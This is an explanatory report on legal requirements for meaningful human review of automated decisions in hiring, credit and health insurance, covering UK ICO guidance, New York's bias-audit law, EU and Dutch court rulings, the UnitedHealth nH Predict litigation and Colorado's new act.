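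The experiments on deference to AI could not have found that managers leave applications unopened. In the University of Washington study, for example, participants had five CVs in front of them, and the researchers measured how closely they followed the recommendations. A manager with a thousand applications can skip most of them, and her ability to spot a bad recommendation makes no difference to the ones she never opens.

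### A process that fails the test and one that passes

The ICO's *Key findings* describes a company that receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs. Suppose Maya applies to a company like this. She first answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether she has the right to work in the UK. She then takes an online assessment, and software scores her using weights the company has set for traits such as adaptability. The manager needs 300 people to interview and already has 1,000 applicants with green scores, so she glances at Maya's red score and clicks "reject".

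A person clicked the button, but this still fails the test because she never considered whether the score was right. In the ICO's example of a process that passes, a recruiter reviews every candidate's score, profile and answers and weighs the tool's recommendation. The recruiter can also consult other material, such as CVs, before deciding whether each candidate goes forward. A recruiter who did this for Maya might notice her three years running a restaurant kitchen, which the assessment didn't cover.

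If 6,000 candidates complete the assessment and the recruiter spends five minutes on each, reviewing them all takes 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. This removes most of the saving the employer wanted from the tool, but the regulator still expects this review at every stage where the employer wants to avoid the rules on automated decisions.

The example that passes the test describes what the recruiter reads, but not whether she ever disagrees with the tool. The experiments showed that someone can read every file and still follow the score nearly every time, so a process could pass this test and change very few results.

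The ICO does not count the outcome of the yes-or-no questions, which some employers call "kill questions", as a decision, because the software only enforces a fixed rule and does not analyse anything about the candidate. That seems sensible for questions about the right to work in the UK. But employers also use these questions for qualifications and skills, and an applicant with a foreign diploma may not know whether to answer yes or no. If she wrongly answers "no" and is rejected, the rules on automated decisions do not give her the right to human review that she might have had if the software had analysed her application.

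### The UK rules since February 2026

The rules cover decisions that software makes alone and that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, the main UK data protection law, software makes a decision alone if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* reports that the regulator's draft guidance lists effects on finance, health and employment among the signs that a decision is significant. The rules can therefore also protect policyholders and people who are refused loans.

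The earlier Article 22 prohibited such decisions unless the person explicitly consented, the decision was necessary for a contract, or the law required or authorised it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which generally allow automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

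All the evidence from employers therefore dates from before the reform, when the law was stricter. Many employers relied on consent or a contract as their legal basis for using applicants' data, but the ICO thinks neither is likely to be appropriate in most recruitment. If so, some employers that rejected people automatically may have had no valid exception under the old law. The reform largely removes this problem for employers, so applicants depend more on the safeguards.

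A stricter rule remains for special category data, which is sensitive information such as a person's health or ethnicity. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, an organisation can use such data in an automated decision only if the person has explicitly consented, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law.

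An organisation that makes a significant automated decision about a person must give her information about the decision, let her make representations (put her side of the case), let her obtain human intervention, and let her contest the result. Maya could therefore ask what the red score was based on, point out her kitchen experience and have a person reconsider her application.

A rejected candidate gets these rights only if the company accepts that software made the decision. Employers in the study that did not accept this had not put the required safeguards in place. Their privacy notices often gave only general information about the tools or referred candidates to another company's policy. Candidates could usually tell that they were taking an automated test, but not that they might be rejected on the result without anyone reading their answers.

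Many employers had ordinary procedures for contesting a hiring decision and getting a person to intervene, and the ICO considers these a good basis to build on. An applicant who knew about such a procedure might get much the same review without the employer admitting that the decision was automated.

### The draft guidance on meaningful involvement

The ICO (2026) consulted on new guidance about automated decisions from 31 March to 29 May 2026. It planned to publish the final version that summer, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, but it is unclear whether it has. The final wording may differ from the draft described here.

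The draft keeps the regulator's long-standing view that human involvement must be active, not token. Inside Privacy reports that the draft adds a non-exhaustive list of criteria for a meaningful review. One is that the reviewer should have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. A manager who knows only that green means good and red means bad would not meet this criterion.

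The draft also covers organisations that can't tell which of their decisions are significant. Freezing a bank account, for example, may be a nuisance to one customer but leave another unable to pay the rent. If an organisation can't confidently tell these cases apart, the regulator encourages it to apply the safeguards to all of them.

The ICO's *Human review*, a checklist for auditing AI systems, gives more practical detail, though it still refers to the old Article 22. It expects organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload, adequate training and enough independence to influence senior decisions, and to log every override with the reasons. It also suggests optional "mystery shopping", which uses deliberately misleading information to test whether reviewers' input is meaningful. This resembles the proposal to plant known errors in a reviewer's workload. It should be more than optional,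 because an override log can't show which errors the reviewer missed.

Guidance does not bind employers as a statute does. Since May 2026, regulations have required the regulator to prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Mondaq does not expect the code to take effect before 2027. Courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases.

### What volunteers and self-description hide

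In 2024, 1% of UK businesses that handle digitised personal data said they used automated decision-making, according to the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects. Among large businesses the figure was 10%. The ICO notes that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support", and infers that actual use is low because people remain involved.

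The regulator's recruitment report, published the same month, gives good reason to doubt that inference. Most employers in it also said that people remained involved, and the regulator thought many of them were wrong. The assessment's finding that 84% of organisations using AI say they check its outputs should be treated with the same caution, because the manager who only glanced at Maya's red score could honestly say that she had checked it.

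For its recruitment findings, the ICO chose employers that seemed likely to use automated tools and heard only from those that agreed to talk. Those employers are probably more confident in their practices than the ones that declined, which would make the problem look smaller. The ICO states that the work was "not an audit or investigation", and it names no employer or tool, so outsiders cannot check its judgements.

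The study also covered processes, not outcomes. It did not establish how many low-scoring candidates would have done the job well, so it gives no rate of wrongful denial and describes no actual case of harm. Few employers could have supplied such evidence, because many had not fully assessed whether their processes were fair or produced biased results. A few did regularly review outcomes for bias.

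An inspector with the power to demand records could learn more without relying on anyone's description. If the hiring software logs which applications a manager opens and for how long, the inspector could compare the applications marked red with those marked green. This would show whether anyone read Maya's answers, but not whether those answers should have got her an interview.

Outsiders can also test the tools directly. *Humanless Resources?*, a July 2026 report by the campaign group Privacy International, describes tests of two recruitment platforms. The same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts. Generic CVs written by AI scored higher than CVs written by people, even though the AI CVs left out obvious information. An employer that knows its tool only through the dashboard would have no reason to suspect either fault. Two platforms are too few to judge the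 market, and the tests do not show how employers use the scores.

European regulators may soon produce more evidence. According to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's data protection authorities, has chosen automated recruitment decisions as the topic of its 2027 joint enforcement work.

### New York City's audits and notices

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and relies much more on publication. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The department's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023) states that an employer must have completed a bias audit within the year before using an automated employment decision tool. Employers must also post a summary of the audit on their website and notify candidates about the tool.

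The notice must tell candidates that they can ask for an alternative process, but the employer does not have to provide one unless another law requires it, for example because of a disability. The law does not ban tools that do badly in the audit. Its premise is that applicants will avoid employers with unfair tools and that employers will choose fairer tools to keep applicants.

That can work only if applicants find the information. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers and the employers' pages on two job sites in October and November 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, about as long as a dedicated applicant might. The researchers then checked the students' findings.

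| Employers | Number searched | Posted a bias audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. Even the audit figure of about 5% may be too high for ordinary employers. The researchers sampled at random from a list of 511 employers, but they had added employers from an earlier search, which had found 14 with published audits. If all 14 were on the list, the sample would be expected to include about 11 of them.

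The students often failed to find the documents after clicking through 17 to 19 pages on average. Some employers put them in a page footer, others in a list of frequently asked questions or a downloadable file. Of the documents that students thought might be bias audits, only 31% were. None of the audits gave applicants enough information to decide whether to apply.

### Why a missing notice need not prove a breach

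An employer that posted no notice might not use such a tool, or it might have sent the notice by email or post, which the law allows. The students could not have seen notices sent that way because they did not submit applications. A missing audit summary is somewhat stronger evidence of noncompliance because employers must post it publicly, but this duty also applies only to employers whose tools the law covers.

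Employers have a great deal of freedom to decide whether the law covers their tools. It covers a tool only if the tool replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that says it gives the score and the interview equal weight would have no obligations to applicants under the law, even if another employer using the same software did.

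Of the 26 employers that answered follow-up emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Outsiders cannot check this, because whether the law applies depends on how much weight managers give to a score. The UK findings suggest that some employers misjudge how much their own managers rely on scores.

Other explanations do involve a breach. An employer may use a covered tool without knowing about the law, or while still waiting for an auditor. It may have paid for an audit and decided not to publish it, or hidden the documents so well that nobody finds them. A search of its website looks much the same in all these cases, lawful or not. Because of this ambiguity, which the researchers call "null compliance", they can count employers that complied but not employers that broke the law.

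Employers with poor results have a reason not to publish. An audit reports impact ratios, which divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, so publishing one may lead to a lawsuit. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 over a year, and a discrimination case can cost far more.

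Only 9 of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The researchers also know of one employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before their search began. The published audits are clearly a poor guide to the tools in use, though the researchers can't prove that employers are hiding bad results. The audits also leave out a fifth of the ratios because the groups were too small, and most of the missing ratios concern Indigenous people.

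### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The city had examined 32 companies and identified one problem, while state auditors identified at least 17 potential problems at the same companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

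The figure of 17 counts potential violations, not companies found to have broken the law. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. They also note that the 32 companies came from lists of employers known to have published audits, so the department had checked employers that were visibly trying to comply and none that had posted nothing. Timko and Schmidt work for a consultancy that sells bias audits and gains from stricter enforcement, but their account of how the companies were selected does not depend on their opinion of the law.

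The state auditors also made test complaints about hiring tools by calling the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. These calls are more informative than the department's own description of its procedures would be, because the auditors did what a rejected applicant would have to do.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. But a shortage of complaints is weak evidence of compliance when most test complaints were misdirected and applicants may not know that a tool assessed them. The department fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another, and promised clearer instructions, staff training and better reviews of audits. It declined to research why complaints were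 so rare, to set up a process for finding unreported violations, or to fully investigate the potential violations that the state auditors had found.

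## Court cases over credit scores, dismissals and denied care

The UK regulator depended on employers that agreed to talk, and New York City's enforcement department waited for complaints. A court can order a company to answer questions and hand over documents, but someone has to sue first and then pursue the case for years. The cases below have clarified when a score counts as a decision, how much a company must explain, and when human involvement is too slight to count, but none has established how accurate the software was.

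### Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR

The European cases depend on two articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. Like the UK's old version, it exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide suitable safeguards.

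Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask an organisation what data it holds about them. If Article 22 covers a decision, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and that word has long been a concern, according to *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a note from the London barristers' chambers Cloisters. A company that can show that a person made the decision may not have to offer a human review or explain the logic.

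The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal would abandon the article's current structure of a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Commission's text would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

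In early 2026, member states discussed a compromise set out in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the Council's draft appears to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) explains that the amendments to the AI Act have moved ahead separately because they were more urgent. Articles 15 and 22 were therefore still unamended in spring 2026, and any final text also needs the European Parliament's agreement.

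### When a credit score is the decision

A lender refused a loan to a person called OQ in the court papers after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score. OQ used Article 15 to ask about the logic behind the score and also wanted data erased (Thomas Helbing, *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*). SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

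This left OQ with no one to explain the decision, because the lender that made it knew only the score, and SCHUFA, which knew how the score was calculated, claimed to have decided nothing. OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse, which took no action against SCHUFA, and then sued the authority in Wiesbaden. In October 2021 the Wiesbaden court asked the EU's highest court whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

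In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted "decision" broadly and ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when it makes, carries out or ends a contract. SCHUFA's software produced the score without human help, and the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost every case. As the National Law Review points out, it is enough that the score makes the person ineligible in practice, even if it doesn't trigger the refusal automatically.

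According to Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, the duties under Article 22 therefore fall on the credit agency as well as the lender. The ruling did not make credit scoring illegal. A German statute permitted it under certain conditions, and the EU judges expressed serious doubts that the statute was compatible with the GDPR but left the question to the court in Wiesbaden.

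The same reasoning could apply to companies that sell hiring tools. If an employer rejects nearly every applicant whom a vendor's software marks red, the vendor may also be making an automated decision. The vendor could hardly defend itself by saying that customers are free to ignore the red mark if they never do.

The test is weak because the Court set no threshold for "draws strongly". Suppose a lender refuses 95 of every 100 applicants with low scores. Its staff may be following the score, or they may be reading each file and noticing the same missed payments that lowered it. To tell the difference, someone would have to change the score on some of the files and see whether the decisions changed. An applicant can't do that, so it matters a great deal whether she or the company has to prove what the staff did.

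### Explaining a refused phone contract

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK details of how the assessment worked. The company went to court, arguing that it didn't have to tell her more because the information was a protected secret, according to Bird & Bird's *CJEU decision on algorithmic transparency and secret protection (CJEU C-203/22)*.

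CK won, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, declined to do so, saying she had already received enough information. She then sued in Vienna's administrative court. Stibbe's *CJEU confirms "right of explanation"* describes the role of the court-appointed expert, who thought CK needed at least her own data, the formula, and the value the company had assigned to her for each factor. In February 2022 the administrative court asked the EU judges how much Article 15 entitled her to know.

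On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025) that CK is entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation is enough. The explanation must let her "understand and challenge the automated decision", according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

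The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell a customer how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. That would have given CK something to check, but the earlier example of Ana's credit card shows that two accurate explanations of one refusal can point to different entries. The judges didn't say which one a company should choose. A company can't give a plausible explanation that doesn't match what the software did, because the explanation must cover the principles "actually applied".

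Checking whether the explanation is true may require the material the company wants to protect. Austrian law generally limited access where it could affect business or trade secrets, according to Inventa, an intellectual property firm. The EU judges did not accept such a general exclusion. Arthur Cox (2025) explains that a company claiming a trade secret must give the information to a court or supervisory authority, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in access in each case.

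This division seems sensible, since CK could do little with a formula and an expert working for the court would need it. But if the court keeps the formula from her, CK can't point out that it treats, say, a recent change of address as a sign of debt. She depends on the expert to notice, and a data protection authority with few technical staff may not have an expert.

Even the successful route was slow. The EU proceedings alone lasted three years, during which the phone contract would have cost CK €360, and after the judgment she still needed a decision in Vienna on what she would receive. Few people would go through this for a phone, but those who come later benefit because they can cite the ruling in a letter.

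### Drivers dismissed by an app

Drivers from the UK and Portugal sued Uber in Amsterdam after it ended their work by closing their accounts over alleged fraud. Other claims sought data from Uber and its competitor Ola. Worker Info Exchange, which helps workers obtain their data, supported the drivers. A district court rejected much of their case in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely sided with them on 4 April 2023.

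Uber maintained that its software only flagged suspicious activity, and that employees on a risk team in Kraków had examined the evidence and made the decisions. If so, the dismissals would fall outside Article 22.

The appeal judges were not convinced that the employees' involvement was much more than symbolic. The drivers never spoke with anyone who could change the result, and Uber's messages to them were general. Uber also told the court little about the qualifications and knowledge of the staff who supposedly made the decisions.

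None of these facts alone proves that the review was meaningless, since someone can study a file carefully without phoning the driver. But Uber knew what its staff had done and could have described it. Under the court's approach, a company that doesn't describe its review bears the consequences, which answers the difficulty left by "draws strongly". The employer of the manager who clicks to confirm a red score would also have to show what she considered before clicking.

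In the access cases, the court ordered the companies to explain more of their automated systems, including Ola's score for the probability that a driver was committing fraud. The companies argued that explanations would reveal trade secrets and help drivers evade fraud checks, but the court did not accept this as a general reason to refuse.

The rulings established that Uber had not shown adequate human involvement in dismissing the drivers and owed them an explanation, but not that the drivers were innocent of fraud. The drivers had to litigate further to get the explanation, and in October 2023 the district court found that Uber had not properly complied in relation to two drivers and owed €584,000 in penalty payments.

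### nH Predict and the end of post-acute care

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His private Medicare plan from UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for almost a year of care until he died, according to an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers (*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*). His estate and other patients sued in November 2023. They want to represent everyone whose benefits the company denied because of a program called nH Predict.

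The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) sets out the patients' allegations. They allege that nH Predict estimates how much care a patient needs after leaving hospital by comparing her with similar patients, and that UnitedHealth used this estimate in place of doctors' judgement. Employees allegedly had to follow it or risk losing their jobs. According to the newsletter, internal documents also set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected length. No court has ruled on whether any of this is true.

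The complaint alleges that the insurer reversed 90% of the denials that patients appealed. It also says that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, according to AGG, a law firm. Like the overturn rates in Medicare's records, the 90% figure leaves out denials that nobody appealed, so it isn't the program's error rate, although social media posts often describe it that way.

UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's fullest account, relying on declarations from its own witnesses. About 2,000 care coordinators (nurses, therapists and similar professionals) can approve care but not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 doctors, called medical directors, who alone can deny care. The company says these doctors apply Medicare's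 criteria to the individual patient and do not rely on nH Predict when they deny care.

The company says the program helps staff and families prepare for a patient's discharge by estimating how long she will stay in a nursing facility, how much function she will regain and what help she will need afterwards. A coordinator can then arrange home care or order safety equipment in time. The company also says coordinators have not used the program in prior authorization reviews since May 2023, and that naviHealth does not use it for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term care hospitals.

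Coordinators also use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs care, although the company says they make the final decision using their clinical judgement. Suppose two patients are recovering at the same pace, but the program predicts a stay of 14 days for one and 21 for the other. If the reviews follow the predictions, the first patient could lose her coverage a week earlier, even if the doctor who reviews her case never sees the prediction. An early review does no harm if the doctor correctly finds that she still needs care. The program's influence therefore depends on how independent and careful the doctors are, which can't be determined from the company's description of their role.

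### Which claims survived

UnitedHealth asked the court to dismiss the case for two reasons. Medicare patients must normally complete every administrative appeal before they sue, and none of the plaintiffs had. Federal Medicare law also overrides most state law on Medicare Advantage plans, and all seven of their claims rested on state law.

On 13 February 2025 Judge John Tunheim excused the patients from completing their appeals before suing UnitedHealth. The patients alleged that whenever someone won an appeal, the company soon issued another denial, and that it paid the few claims that got close to the end of the process, so nobody received the final decision needed to sue. If that was true, finishing the appeals was practically impossible. The judge also considered that patients who had to pay for care or go without it could suffer harm that later payment would not repair. At this stage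 of a US case, a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so he did not find that UnitedHealth had obstructed appeals.

The second objection was more successful, because federal law overrode five of the claims, including insurance bad faith and unfair insurance practices. Two claims survived, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the duty of good faith that the law implies in a contract. UnitedHealth had told members in its policy documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make decisions about their care. The judge could decide whether the company had kept that promise by looking at those documents, without ruling on Medicare's standards.

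This makes the legal question much narrower than the public argument about the case. The court will not decide whether Lokken needed more rehabilitation or how often nH Predict is wrong. A win for the patients would show that UnitedHealth let software do what it had promised people would do, whether or not the software was accurate. UnitedHealth could win even if its doctors denied necessary care. An insurer could also avoid similar claims in future by removing the promise from its documents, which would not protect patients.

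Under the European ruling in the SCHUFA case, a court would ask whether the denials drew strongly on the prediction. Because of the contract, the question in Minnesota is instead who made the decisions. It is not yet clear whether a doctor who merely signed a denial based on the program's prediction would count as having made one.

### The discovery order and what followed

In US litigation, discovery is the process by which each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial. UnitedHealth tried to limit it, at first by proposing a preliminary stage on whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named plaintiffs' cases. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins rejected the proposal. On 9 March 2026, she issued her second major discovery ruling, *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026), which gave the patients much of what they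 wanted.

| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | It need not produce |
|---|---|---|
| The program | Documents on how nH Predict works, its goals and its use, and the names of its developers | Its data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines |
| Care decisions | Policies and training for nursing facilities since January 2017 | The same for rehabilitation hospitals and long-term care hospitals |
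| Money | Documents on buying naviHealth to handle post-acute claims, and on expected savings | The group's overall value, revenue and profits |
| Staff | Evaluations, pay and discipline of those who make post-acute care recommendations | Disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees |
| Oversight | Documents and members of its AI Review Board, and government investigations of AI in post-acute claims | Internal investigations of other algorithms |

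The company must also identify the staff involved in ending coverage, but only for 300 patients, because a full list would have included thousands of employees. Elkins did not rule on whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions, calling that a question about the merits that the parties can argue later.

Leaving out the source code was reasonable because the question was who decided, and emails about why the company built the program and how it disciplined coordinators are better evidence of that. But without the data and rules, the patients' experts will find it hard to test the predictions, so the case may end without any independent measure of their accuracy.

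The order cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Elkins treated this finding as a reason to look at earlier records. The finding doesn't show that nH Predict caused the increase, because naviHealth took over the management of these claims in the same month nH Predict came into use. New managers with stricter instructions could have had the same effect. Records from before and after the change might help separate the two explanations, particularly if they show when the instructions changed.

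Since then the parties have argued mainly about money and deadlines. The patients say that members overpaid for policies worth less than UnitedHealth had promised (Estate of Gene B. Lokken, *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). This theory would let them claim damages without proving that each person needed more care. UnitedHealth wanted to defend itself with the filed-rate doctrine, which can bar claims over prices that a regulator has approved. The patients objected in August that the company had missed the deadline by more than a year.

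UnitedHealth Group filed its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) on 4 September. The company admits that Lokken was a member, that his records show the fractures, and that his plan did not cover services after the denial. It denies the central allegations about nH Predict. It also notes that the court has not certified a class, so the plaintiffs cannot yet sue on behalf of other patients. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had given the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert evidence on class certification.

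Georgetown Law tracks similar suits against Humana and Cigna. The Cigna case concerns a different system, which allegedly let doctors deny claims in batches at about one claim per second. On 30 October the plaintiffs asked a California court to approve a class of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

### Job applicants who sue the software's seller

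American job applicants have brought two kinds of legal claim against companies that sell hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its system and got none. He also alleges that one rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied.

Workday replied that employers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly left it to Workday's software to reject applicants. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling found that the software discriminates. Like the SCHUFA judgment, they deal with whether the supplier of a score can be responsible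 for how its customers use it.

To win such a claim, applicants generally need figures showing that the software disadvantaged a protected group. Individuals don't have these figures, and the search for New York's bias audits showed that employers publish few of them. The claim therefore depends on obtaining them through discovery.

In January 2026 two job applicants sued Eightfold AI in California. They argue that its scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which also lets borrowers see their credit files. If they are right, applicants would have the right to be notified, to get a copy of the report and to dispute mistakes in it, without having to prove discrimination. Eightfold disputes the allegations. The CFPB issued guidance in 2024 that took a view similar to the applicants', but withdrew it in May 2025, so the court will have to interpret the statute without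 it.

Access to a score would help an applicant whose file contains somebody else's employment history. It would do less for an applicant with an accurate file and a low score, because the right to see a report does not include a right to know why the software gave that score.

### Cost, delay and the cases nobody hears about

Litigation can reveal things that no survey or voluntary inspection would. UnitedHealth had to state on the record who may deny care and what nH Predict is for, and lawyers can question witnesses about that account. But the public may not see the documents behind it, because much of what companies produce in discovery stays confidential unless it becomes evidence at a hearing or trial. A settlement would probably leave the public with the competing accounts it has now.

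Reviewing documents for such a case is expensive. By February 2026, before the order that widened its duties, UnitedHealth had 37,749 documents to review and had handed over more than 5,500 of them. At two minutes per document, reading the whole set once would take over 1,200 hours. Lawyers will take on such a case if they can claim on behalf of thousands of people, but they are much less likely to do so for one patient who lost a week of care.

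Carol Clemens, Frank Chester Perry and William Hull were suing in their own names when Judge Tunheim ruled in February 2025. By September 2026 all three had died, and their estates had replaced them as plaintiffs. Even if the case leads to a payment, an explanation or a faster appeal can no longer help them.

The cases that reach a judgment are also not representative. Most potential claims probably never reach a lawyer, since people who don't know that software was involved have no reason to suspect it, and a €10 phone contract is rarely worth a lawsuit. A company has good reason to settle when the evidence against it is plain, and the disputes that continue tend to involve uncertain law or very large sums.

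The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, alleging that it had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One applicant had reportedly noticed the age filter when she applied again with a later date of birth and got an interview. The company settled in 2023 for $365,000 without admitting wrongdoing, so no court decided what the software had done.

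If the Lokken plaintiffs are right, an insurer can also avoid a ruling on its methods before a case gets to court, at a small cost each time, by paying every claim that is about to reach a final decision. Counting only final decisions would then make it look as if the insurer almost never loses. The small number of judgments against companies that use such software is therefore poor evidence that the software rarely goes wrong. The number of lawsuits doesn't measure the software's errors either, because people can sue over correct decisions and a single large class action attracts more attention than thousands of refusals that nobody contests.

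## What recent laws require of a human review

The patients suing UnitedHealth rely on a promise in their policy documents that clinical staff would make the decisions. A statute can impose a similar duty on every company and spell out what a reviewer must do. Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, defines "meaningful human review" in some detail. But it lets companies refuse a review that is not "commercially reasonable", exempts most health insurance decisions, and leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general.

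### When Colorado's law applies

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), signed on 14 May, covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. It applies when software "materially influences" such a decision, which means that the software's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking applicants or limiting the options. The act does not cover tools used only to summarise or organise information for a person to read.

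The test in UK law is whether a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. Colorado's act applies if the software made a difference to the decision, so an employer there is still covered even if a manager checks each result, as *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026), by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, explains. Colorado employers therefore have much less reason to call a tool "decision support", the label many UK employers used to avoid offering safeguards.

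It can still be hard to prove that a score affected an outcome, since a manager may have reached the same conclusion from the application itself. Rules that the Colorado Department of Law adopted on 19 November address this by shifting the burden of proof to employers. The rules presume that a score, ranking or recommendation influenced a hiring decision if the employer reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process" (quoted in Staney, 2026, *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*). An employer can rebut this with evidence about what else the recruiter looked at, how much time she had and whether she could disagree. The Amsterdam judges treated Uber similarly when it failed to describe what its risk team did.

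An interim draft of the rules, published on 6 October, gives more detail about such evidence. According to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), it helps the employer if the decision-maker independently analysed substantial primary evidence or reached a result that contradicted the software. Internal instructions to treat the software's output as authoritative count against the employer. The presumption that a tool influences the decision is broad. In one of the draft's examples, it applies to a tool that scores candidates for promotion even if the manager interviews all of them and reads their files, as National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) reports.

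The act gives patients much less protection. Organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, include most health plans and many providers. They must follow the act's rules on explanations and human review only when they make employment decisions or decide who qualifies for financial assistance. Otherwise, they need only give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies. Insurers subject to a separate Colorado statute on algorithms and unfair discrimination also count as complying with the act in their insurance business. The woman whose insurer stops paying for rehabilitation on a predicted date therefore has no right to a review under the act.

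### What a refused person can ask for

An employer or lender must give clear notice of the software before using it, and a prominent link near the application form is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in plain language, explain the person's rights, and tell them how to get more information. They can then ask to correct inaccurate data and have a human reconsider the decision.

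The table compares the statute with the October draft. The adopted rules may differ from the draft in their details.

| | Statute | October draft rules |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome | Presumed if the decision-maker sees a score or ranking and the decision matches it |
| Reasons | Description of the decision and the software's role | A specific account of that role, including whether the refusal was automatic |
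| New evidence | Reviewer considers "relevant, available primary evidence" | Reviewer also considers the person's individual circumstances |
| Reviewer's authority | Can approve, modify or override the decision | The same, with protection from steering and retaliation |
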